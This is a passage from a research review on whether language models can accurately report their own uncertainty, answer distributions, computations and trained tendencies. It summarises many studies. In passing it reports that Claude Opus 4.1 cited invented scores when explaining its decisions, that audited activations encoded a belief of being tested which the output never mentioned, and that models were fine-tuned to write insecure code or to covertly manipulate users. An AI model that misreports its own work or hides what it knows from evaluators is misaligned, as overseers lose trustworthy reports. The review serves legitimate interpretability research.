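Ackerman had given the models the same questions without a teammate and, where possible, recorded the entropy of their answers. A model that uses its uncertainty should delegate high-entropy questions more often. But a model might also delegate questions just because they look hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic and length, and for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. In most of the models tested this way, entropy still correlated significantly with delegation, at up to nearly 0.5.

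A model might delegate more often when it is uncertain without having any access to its uncertainty. It replies with either an answer letter or a letter that means "delegate". If it gives each of four answers a probability of 0.17 and "delegate" 0.32, "delegate" is the most likely reply only because no answer stands out. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which selected models first decided whether to answer, then saw the question again before answering. The link between uncertainty and delegation was weaker but generally remained.

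Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were that they would get each question right. In most cases, these reports followed entropy less closely than the decisions in the game did, and visible signs of difficulty more closely. This suggests that models rely more on general knowledge about hard questions when they state their confidence than when they act on it. However, some of the difference may come from the 50 sample questions and the models' own earlier answers, which models saw in the game but not when asked directly.

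Models' explanations for their decisions were even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 received no feedback on its own answers, but it sometimes justified a decision by citing its score. In one explanation it claimed to have got 22% right, and in another 64%.

In the game, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team beat the better of the two players, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets. One reason is that some models hardly ever delegate, even to a teammate who has been right every time. In an earlier report on the game, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, GPT-4.1 delegated too little and Grok 3 too much. A model that answers a question it should have delegated may lack access to its own uncertainty, or it may have access but tend to answer anyway. The same ambiguity affects tests that count how often models guess instead of saying that they don't know.

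A second game tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. Ackerman showed them questions they had answered before, told them their answers had been wrong without showing them those answers, and asked for different ones. Three OpenAI models changed their answers more often than under a neutral prompt, and random choice, picking implausible options or adding noise could not explain the pattern of changes. But even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

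### Describing a distribution and producing it

In another kind of task, models do better when they state probabilities than when researchers measure their behaviour. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models how groups such as Democrats or Republicans would answer survey questions. They obtained each distribution in three ways: from the token probabilities of the answer options, from a sequence of 30 simulated answers that the model wrote out, and from percentages that it stated directly. They measured error by total variation distance,

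TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

which is zero for a perfect match and one for distributions with no overlap. The distance between the cat predictor's implicit and stated distributions is ½ (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0), or 0.3.

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.244 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.328 |
| Token probabilities | 0.550 | 0.495 |

Giving every option the same probability, which requires no knowledge of the group, would have produced an error of 0.363. The token probabilities did worse than this, and were concentrated on one or two options. Flattening GPT-4's probabilities by adjusting the temperature reduced its error to 0.273, so much of the error came from excessive certainty. The same adjustment helped Llama only a little.

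Meister and colleagues call the difference between stated percentages and written sequences the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Their measure exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a sequence of 30 answers can't match most distributions exactly. Even 30 random draws from the true distribution would have had an average error of 0.115. This problem doesn't affect the token probabilities, which did worst.

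The pattern persists in newer models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with records of people playing economic games. Each model either played repeatedly as one person or described how the whole population would play. The error was the average distance that probability would have to move to match people's choices, on a scale from 0 to 100. For first moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 21.3 when it played and 5.4 when it described the population, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 24.9 to 6.5.

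A game in which each player decides how much of $100 to give to a stranger shows what probably goes wrong. All nine proprietary models had the same error, 25.8, which suggests that they gave the same amount nearly every time, probably half, whereas people vary much more. A model can represent how people vary and still consistently choose the answer it rates best.

The opposite happened with Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. Its error on first moves was 16.9 when it played and 32.3 when it described the population. Training a model to behave like a varied group of people evidently doesn't ensure that it can describe the group.

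The distributions in these results are facts about other people, so the results don't show that models can report their own distributions. In their simplest experiment, Meister and colleagues told a model the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model could state the coin's probability fairly accurately, but its token probabilities for heads and tails were far off. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the model gives "H" a probability of 0.98, "70%" correctly describes the coin but not the model's output. A model that describes the world well could therefore appear able to report its own distribution whenever that distribution happens to match the one it is describing.

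### Summarising one's own answers

A direct test is to have models describe the spread of their own answers. In *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) developed a score called SelfReflect for these descriptions. They collect 50 answers from a model and obtain a summary such as "most likely Canberra, but possibly Sydney". They then take further answers from the same model and hide one word at a time. A second model guesses each hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, the two sets of guesses will match. The score measures the difference between them, so lower is better.

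They tested 16 models on 3,000 questions. The table gives scores, multiplied by 1,000, for three of the larger models.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Summary on request | Reasoning, then summary | 20 samples, then summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

When asked to summarise all their possible answers, these models did worse than if they had given just one. Reasoning first made the summaries even worse, and models trained to reason did no better. A single answer is a strong baseline, because Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time to half the questions, and for those a single answer is the ideal summary. But a model with access to its own distribution would give one answer to such questions and list alternatives for the others.

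Qwen's sampled answers agreed on 54% of the questions, but on two thirds of those, the summary it wrote after reasoning still suggested other possibilities. Some of these may have been reasonable guesses at the true answer. On one question set, the summaries written after reasoning contained more of the true answer than ordinary answers did, with an average overlap of 64.0% compared with 59.5%. A summary can therefore be more useful to someone who wants the truth, even if it describes what the model would have said less accurately.

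Models produced better summaries after reading 20 of their own answers. This is self-simulation in text, which requires no privileged access, and it takes about three times as long as an ordinary answer. People who summarised samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90 on a smaller set of questions, and the model scored 88.

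## Explaining learned skills and preferences

A model that can report which answer it will give may still be unable to report how it gets that answer. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, but its activations show that it used a different method.

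### How a model adds two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculation using a more readable stand-in for the model, built from components called features, which often each represent one recognisable thing. They found two sets of steps running in parallel, neither of which carries a 1. One set estimates the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other handles only the last digits, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. A rough estimate is enough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so it only has to be within 5 of the right answer.

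The model used the same features in the conversation where it gave its schoolbook explanation, so it had not switched methods. It also uses the last-digit feature where the addition is less obvious. To predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, it has to add 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9" changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998, so the feature does affect the result.

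According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to add in a different way. The blog post on training incentives would lead to a similar explanation.

The example is limited because it is a single conversation, and the tracing method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The model may also have interpreted "how did you get that?" as a request to show its working, which is what a teacher usually means by the question. Its answer was also partly right, since it had added the numbers and named that rule correctly, but it described the wrong procedure for carrying it out.

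Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar split between using knowledge and reporting it. The paper calls the set of activations a model is ready to put into words the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

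### A lookup task with an unstated step

Every language model is trained on many explanations of addition, so a correct explanation from one would prove little. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) instead trained two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on tasks whose rules the researchers knew and, in two cases, had invented. The models were trained to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The tasks were sorting numbers, looking up colours in tables, playing a game on a 4×4 board and solving chess puzzles.

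The lookup task gives the model two tables and a pair of Greek letters. Suppose the tables are these:

| Letter | Number |
|---|---|
| α | 14 |
| β | 9 |
| γ | 3 |

| Number | Colour |
|---|---|
| 5 | green |
| 6 | blue |
| 11 | red |
| 23 | yellow |

For the pair α and β, the correct answer is green. The model has to find 14 and 9 in the first table, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find 5 in the second. The instructions don't mention subtraction, so the model has to learn that step from examples. Both tables change at random from one example to the next, so memorising answers doesn't help. A model that succeeds with new tables has almost certainly calculated the difference somehow, and an explanation that leaves out this step is incomplete or wrong.

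After training, the researchers asked each model to justify an answer it had just given. For every task except chess, they also asked it in a separate conversation to explain the rules. Another model, which had the true rules, graded the replies. The models' accuracy rose on all four tasks, but they generally made up reasons for their answers instead of giving correct ones. They had some success stating the rule only on sorting, and even there they sometimes said they had sorted by the length of the written number and then alphabetically.

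Sorting is also weak evidence of self-knowledge. Increasing order is the first rule most people would guess, and the model could see the sorted list when it justified its answer. Correct answers were misleading in a variant of the lookup task, where the rule was to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. A trained model often stated this rule correctly, but the researchers later found that it had guessed addition about as often before any training.

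### A board game, with and without written reasoning

In the board game, each player has one piece, which moves one square at a time along a row or column. A player wins by capturing the other piece from a "hot" square; captures from ordinary squares are not allowed. Hot squares alternate with ordinary ones like the colours on a chessboard, so when the two pieces stand side by side, exactly one of them can capture the other. The models learned to play but invented false rules when asked to explain their moves.

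This failure is harder to interpret than the one on the lookup task. The game has only 480 positions (16 squares for one piece, 15 for the other, and two players who could move next), so a model could learn a good move for each position without ever representing the idea of a hot square. It would then have no rule to report.

Ryd and colleagues expected models that reasoned in writing to do better. They used reinforcement learning to train both models on the same game, letting them write freely before each move. The models learned to play, but their written reasoning about the rules was incoherent or hard to read, and they still couldn't state the rules afterwards. Llama gave incorrect rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it didn't know them, even as its play improved. One commenter found this unsurprising because the reward depended on the move, so writing "I know the rules" would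 not have increased it.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. They trained the models on one narrow format, and performance often dropped when the task changed slightly. For example, a model that had learned to sort lists did notably worse at inserting a number into a list that was already sorted. Knowledge this narrow may be unavailable when a question comes in a different form. The tasks were also simple, and the researchers used only a few small models. Training damaged the models' general ability to explain things, especially in chess, where they tended to answer questions with more chess moves. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training reduced this damage but didn't prevent it, so the chess result doesn't show whether the models lacked access to their reasons or could no longer discuss chess.

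### Tendencies that models can describe

Betley and colleagues got a much more positive result in 2025. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky lotteries over safe ones, without any description of it. As Lindsey recounts, a model trained this way described its attitude to lotteries as "Risk-seeking", even though nothing in the conversation showed how it had been choosing.

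In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments with open models. One model learned to take risks and another to write insecure code. Others learned to manipulate a person into saying the word "ring" or "spring" without saying it themselves. After fine-tuning across all layers, the models' answers showed awareness of the behaviour 100% of the time for risk, 82% for insecure code and about 70% for the two words.

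A single vector added to the activations in one layer did almost as well. The researchers optimised it only to reproduce the trained behaviour, yet the models described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 87% of answers about code. The risk and code vectors had almost nothing in common. Adding the code vector produced "risk-seeking" answers only about 10% of the time, so the models weren't simply accepting any description of themselves.

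Researchers disagree about what these reports show. Lindsey thinks they require privileged access and come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But the training that made a model take risks may also have made it describe itself as a risk-taker, without either depending on the other. The single vector fits this explanation well, because a vector that represents riskiness could push a model towards both the risky lottery and the word "risky". Similarly, planting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" without recognising anything.

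Even so, the reports can change with behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, and then on data that reverses the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired models did. A common cause of the behaviour and the ratings would also produce this pattern, but the mechanism may not matter to a user who only wants a warning.

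### Reporting the weight of each attribute

"Risk-seeking" is a single word, and a model could hit on it without knowing much about how it makes decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 imaginary decision-makers, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The decision-maker always chose the option with the higher value of

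Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the option's score on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight. Suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 60 and ceiling height −90, and ignore the other three attributes. A flat that scores 0.9 for area and 0.8 for height is worth 54 − 72, or −18. One that scores 0.5 and 0.1 is worth 30 − 9, or 21. Macbeth takes the smaller flat with the low ceilings, which common sense would not predict.

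The researchers showed the models 50 choices by each decision-maker but never the weights. They then had each model make 50 new choices per decision-maker and used these to estimate the weights it had learned. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table shows how these reports correlated with the learned weights.

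| Source of the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports were almost uncorrelated with the weights, so the fine-tuned models couldn't have been making an informed guess about what Macbeth would want. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they made no choices in the conversations where they reported the weights.

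For the last row, the researchers trained each model on the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested it on the other half. The weights were random, so a model couldn't work out Thor's weights for refrigerators from Macbeth's for flats. The training must therefore have improved how the models turned what they had learned into reports. Some of that improvement may have come from using the number scale more consistently, for example across flats and refrigerators.

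The improvement also extended to preferences the researchers hadn't instilled. They asked the models to choose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and estimated the weights behind those choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. General knowledge is a more serious alternative explanation here, because the same ideas about what Jean Valjean would like could shape both the choices and the reports. Researchers could check this by testing whether GPT-4o-mini's reports match GPT-4o's choices equally well.

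After training, the models' correlations come close to the averages of 0.80 and 0.86 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the human ones are averages of each person's own correlation, while the models' pool attributes from many kinds of decision.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on choices might have made the models tend to report the right weights without examining anything. But a common cause of the choices and the reports would have to be quite detailed, because it would have to make both reflect five separate weights for each of 100 decision-makers.

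### Tendencies nobody trained in

Instilled preferences are strong and fairly simple, which may make them unusually easy to report. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine sets of behavioural tests to examine whether 12 models could predict tendencies they already have. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and the models had to predict how this rate would vary by academic subject.

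The models' predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04 when they were given just a description of the situation. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when the researchers showed them the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", the answers correlated with the models' behaviour at 0.28. A model's answers about itself also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with a difference of 0.02.

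When models were asked about themselves rather than AI agents in general, the one clear difference was that they predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower. This suggests that some of the failure comes from models predicting too favourably about themselves rather than from missing information. This bias can't explain all of the failure, because a model that understated every rate by the same amount would still get a perfect correlation between predicted and actual rates.

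These results don't contradict Plunkett and colleagues, who gave their models random preferences that no other model shared and then found traces of them in the reports. But the results make it risky to assume that a model that can describe an instilled preference can also describe its ordinary behaviour. Self-knowledge can also add little to predictions where the models all behave alike. On tests of academic ability, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to individual models. On some tests of following a company's policies, most of that variation was specific to individual models, but predictions were still poor. The models saw only the start of a long interaction in those tests, however, so they may have been unable to foresee how it would go.

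### Training models to explain their computations

Attribute weights summarise a pattern of choices without describing the steps inside the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to describe these steps too. They used existing interpretability methods to find the right answers, fine-tuned models to give them, and tested the models on new cases.

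In one task, the model being explained completes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer must identify whether the answer changes and, if so, what the new answer is. In another task, a multiple-choice question ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer must describe what would happen to the answer if the hint were removed. The table shows how often each explainer's account of Qwen3 8B was fully correct.

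| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing it did so in about half. Training made a large difference, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama did.

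Li and colleagues attribute this advantage to privileged access, but the hint task may require only self-simulation. Qwen can work out how it would answer without the hint, while Llama has to learn how a different model would answer. Qwen could therefore do well without observing how the hint influenced it.

A third task also tested explanations from a more closely related model. The explainer received a pattern of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and had to describe the text that produces it. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where the pattern would be strong. On ordinary activations, the average correlation was 0.50 when Llama 3.1 8B explained itself and 0.49 when its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, explained it. Qwen3 8B scored 0.21, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.34 at best. Success therefore depended more on having similar activations than on being the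 same model, which weakens the case for privileged access in the strict sense. Song, Mahowald and Hu's study of grammar, which compared nearly identical models, supports a similar conclusion.

The explainer in these experiments is also a fine-tuned copy of the model it explains, which stays unchanged. Li and colleagues accept this because they want to explain existing models. But training a model to describe itself may change it. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning models on records of their own behaviour changed that behaviour, so the models' descriptions were partly of how they had behaved before fine-tuning.

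### A recognisable character or a bare rule

A commenter on the post by Ryd and colleagues offers a possible explanation for why a model could report that it takes risks but not that it subtracts two numbers. A model may learn a pattern either as a trait of the character it plays or as a bare association between inputs and outputs. Texts are full of risk-takers, so a model that learns to choose risky lotteries can adopt a familiar character and describe it. No familiar type of person converts Greek letters into numbers and subtracts them, so the model may learn only the association. It would then have no reason to mention subtraction when it speaks as its usual character.

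This would explain why models can describe themselves as harmful or as writers of insecure code. Bozoukov and colleagues similarly suggest that models adopt "self-aware personas" for particular contexts. But a persona that ordinary language has a name for can't be necessary for self-report, because models also reported fairly well on preferences that characters in fiction rarely or never have, such as Macbeth disliking high ceilings to a degree of −90, or secretly wanting someone to say "ring".

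The evidence better fits a slightly different distinction, between favouring or avoiding something that has a name and following a procedure. Risk, high ceilings and the word "ring" are all things a model can favour or avoid. Subtraction in the lookup task is a step in a procedure and doesn't favour any particular colour. A model could report a preference by detecting, or merely expressing, what it favours or avoids, but to report the procedure it would have to represent what it did with the two numbers. This explanation is speculative, and the studies differ in too many other ways to test it.

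The studies differ in the form of their questions. Plunkett and colleagues named the attributes and asked for their weights, and Bozoukov and colleagues often asked for one word or a number. Ryd and colleagues asked for open-ended explanations, which also reveal less of what people know after learning an artificial grammar. Ryd and colleagues could instead ask whether the model adds, subtracts or multiplies the two numbers, and compare its answers with those it gave before training. The studies also differ in model size, though Bozoukov and colleagues got perfect scores on risk with a model of only 9 billion parameters. Training one model on both the lookup task and a risk preference, then asking equally specific questions about each, would remove both differences.

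### Reading the activations instead

The lens that Gurnee and colleagues used to find the J-space can show some of the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, so researchers don't have to rely on the model's own explanation. When they asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The same tool might show "five" in a model working on the lookup task. If it did, the model would be failing to mention the difference as a reason despite having it in a form it could put into words.

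*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating activations into whole sentences. The method trains two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

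The describing copy is a language model, so it can write something plausible that isn't true. Its training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation but doesn't directly reward faithful ones. The researchers therefore checked the audit's findings with other methods.

Tools like these may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to inspecting activations directly, partly because it expects reading a model's outputs and written reasoning to catch fewer problems.

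## Training models to report their own answers and uncertainty

Fine-tuning can make a model's reports match its behaviour in at least three ways. Suppose a model gives "mat" an implicit probability of 0.5 but reports 0.8, and after training the two numbers match. Training may have taught the model to use its existing probability to produce the report. It may have taught the model a separate predictor, which produces 0.5 without using that probability. Or it may have changed the implicit probability to match the report. The last column of the table shows what the model would report in each case if researchers then changed its implicit probability to 0.3 without retraining its reports.

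| What training did | Implicit probability | Report | Report after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a route | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Taught a separate predictor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moved the behaviour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Telling these apart requires measuring the behaviour again after training, and then changing it. Training can also do more than one of these at once.

### Learning to predict one's own answers

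Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about what they would say. They gave a model a prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and recorded its answer at a temperature of 0. In a separate conversation, they asked for the second character of the answer it would give to that prompt, and trained it to reply with the right character. They also asked whether an answer would be an even number, or whether it would be the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers asked for a property of the answer because the model could give the answer itself just by responding to the prompt.

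Each model was trained on about 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts and tested on six other sets with the same kinds of question. Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer to each kind of question. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That gain doesn't show privileged access, because a model could learn from the examples what it tends to say, as any outsider could. The researchers therefore took the first model, M1, and trained a second model, M2, on the same facts about M1. Training had slightly changed M1's answers, so M2 learned from the answers M1 gave afterwards. Both models then predicted M1's answers to new prompts.

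| Model being predicted (M1) | M1's accuracy | M2's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, so the result can't be due to one of them being better at the task. More data wouldn't have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama hardly rose after 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. The older GPT-3.5 was only 0.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting itself than another model trained to predict it.

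The researchers chose pairs of models that behave differently, so the experiment lacks the near-twin control that Song, Mahowald and Hu used for grammar. To predict Llama, GPT-4o has to learn from examples which animals Llama tends to name, while Llama only has to name the animal it would have named anyway. A near twin of Llama would name mostly the same animals, so it might predict Llama almost as well. One critic compared the result to fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half of a dataset. The two linear fits will probably agree best with each other, even though linear regression doesn't introspect.

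### Matching a distribution without stating it

The finding closest to the reporting gap concerns a model's whole distribution of answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it is asked instead for the second character of the answer it would give, it should say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. Binder and colleagues call this calibration, but in this report's terms it is closer to faithfulness, because it measures whether a model's reports match its own behaviour.

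They sampled each model 20 times on each prompt and each question, then compared the two distributions of answers. For the second character of Llama's answers in the animal task, the average difference was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after it. For GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, the difference was still 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so Llama can't have learned the other probabilities from them. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties, but GPT-4o showed it on several.

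However, the model said "a" in about 70% of its runs without ever writing "70%". This could happen if the model picks one animal internally in each run and reports its second letter. You can find out how often a random number generator produces numbers ending in 7 by running it many times and looking at the last digits, without knowing how it works. Stating the probability after a single run is harder. A critic suggested asking models for their three most likely answers and the probability of each, then comparing these with the models' real distribution of answers. One of the paper's authors thought this would be an interesting experiment.

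### Changing the behaviour afterwards

If a model had memorised facts about itself, its reports should go out of date when its behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4o model already trained to predict its own behaviour. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and included no questions about what it would say. This also changed its answers to prompts outside the new training set. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

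This is good evidence against a separate predictor that stores the old answers, and it doesn't fit the idea that the behaviour had changed to match the reports. The predictions still match the changed model's behaviour poorly, since anyone who gave that model the prompt at a temperature of 0 would get nearly every answer right. Predictions also matched the old answers fairly often, so the model may have kept some of what it had learned about itself before its behaviour changed. GPT-4 gave similar results, and GPT-3.5 gave weaker ones.

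### Whether the question is only a rephrasing

The main objection to the study is that training may only teach a model to ignore the words "if someone asked you". Take the question "If someone asked you for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would the third letter of your answer be?" A trained model may treat this as "What is the third letter of the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji?" If its answer would be "Honduras", it outputs "n". That takes two steps of silent reasoning, like naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". On this account, M1 beats M2 because M1 is more likely to produce the same country both times.

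Some of the authors replied that the new question is not a simple rephrasing, because the original answer is "Honduras" and answering the new question takes a further computation. They added that two capable models can both work out who Clinton's mother was, since the facts are in their training data, whereas M2 couldn't work out M1's answers even after training on thousands of them. Models also did badly before training, when GPT-3.5 was worse at predicting itself than Llama was at predicting GPT-3.5. That would be strange if the question were an obvious rephrasing.

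That last point doesn't rule out the critic's claim that models learn the rephrasing during training and do something more confused before it. The test with changed behaviour doesn't rule it out either, because fine-tuning on Claude's answers would change which country comes to mind under both questions.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. One author agreed that the words "if you were asked" might not matter, and the paper proposes self-simulation as the likely mechanism. The critic would reserve the word "introspection" for a model that can describe its behaviour at a higher level, for example by predicting that it would give a violent film a bad review, without first writing the review. For the reporting gap, whether a model's reports match its behaviour matters more than whether they count as introspection. Here they match to some extent, probably because the model runs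 the behaviour again to produce the report.

### Long answers and unfamiliar questions

If a model predicts its own answer by simulating it in a single step, it should fail when the answer is long, and this is what happened. Models trained in the same way did no better than always guessing the most common reply when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. GPT-4o also did no better than this baseline when predicting the third word of its output.

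Models learned to predict some of their own behavior without needing privileged access to it. For example, they learned to predict whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

The training didn't carry over to other kinds of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues tested their models on a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their situation. The models improved at predicting tokens, a task that resembles the training questions, but didn't improve consistently on the other tasks. They also didn't get better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

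### Controls for a generic self-description

Blandfort and Pawar asked whether training can give models knowledge of their general tendencies, such as how often they abandon a correct answer under pressure. Without this training, their models mostly described AI assistants in general rather than themselves, and the study's controls support this interpretation. The average of other models' self-reports, given after seeing the test questions, correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the model's own self-reports. Part of that difference may come from averaging, which removes noise. But the correlation was higher still, at 0.53, for other models' measured behaviour, which involves no self-report.

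Another control gave models a record of past behaviour. Reading its own record raised a model's correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same record. Because Claude might just be better at reading the record, the researchers also had each of six models read every model's record. The correlation was 0.24 when models read their own records and 0.25 when they read another model's. On four evaluations, larger models' unaided self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of small models, a difference the study could not distinguish from zero (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17).

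### When training moves what it measures

For the training experiment, Blandfort and Pawar wanted a tendency that other models don't share. They used the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no". A model that endorses it 70% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second has a gap of 0.3. These gaps hardly correlate across models, although how often models say "yes" correlates strongly.

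The researchers measured four models' answers, then showed each model examples of one kind of question and trained it to state how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes". They tested each model on 40 categories of question that were not in the training data, and measured its behaviour again. The table shows the correlation between the gaps implied by each model's predictions and its real gaps.

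| Model | Before training | After, with new behaviour | After, with old behaviour | Average change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Training the models to describe themselves changed their behaviour, by as much as 27 percentage points for Llama. A researcher who compared the trained Qwen's predictions only with its old behaviour would have overestimated how well they matched its new behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's figures, the trained Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old behaviour, which contradicts their claim that it partly describes the model it used to be. Llama's reports may have followed its behaviour, or training may have pulled its behaviour towards its reports.

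Gemma and Qwen also did surprisingly well before any training. The models' gaps hardly resemble each other, so general knowledge of AI assistants doesn't obviously explain this result. But the models could see example questions and may have worked out how they would answer.

A model's self-description can also become more accurate because the model becomes more ordinary. If it starts to behave like other models, a generic answer will fit it better, even if it has learned nothing about itself. The researchers checked for this on DiscrimEval, a test of whether a model's decisions vary with a person's age, race or gender. They took the rise in the correlation between self-report and behaviour, and subtracted the rise in the correlation between other models' average behaviour and this model's behaviour:

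self-specific gain = Δr(self-report) − Δr(other models' average).

The difference was 0.29 for Gemma (0.41 − 0.12) and 0.09 for Llama (0.22 − 0.13). All four models showed some gain. But when the researchers trained Llama with the method of Binder and colleagues, the difference was about zero, so its self-reports improved on this test only because its behaviour had become more typical. DeepSeek's behaviour, by contrast, became less typical. Subtracting correlations is a rough correction, but it catches a mistake that a simple before-and-after comparison would miss.

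The gains were narrow. Gemma's self-report score rose from 0.00 to 0.41 on DiscrimEval but fell from −0.11 to −0.34 on the test of giving way to users. Its average over four evaluations rose only from 0.03 to 0.07.

### One answer or a tendency

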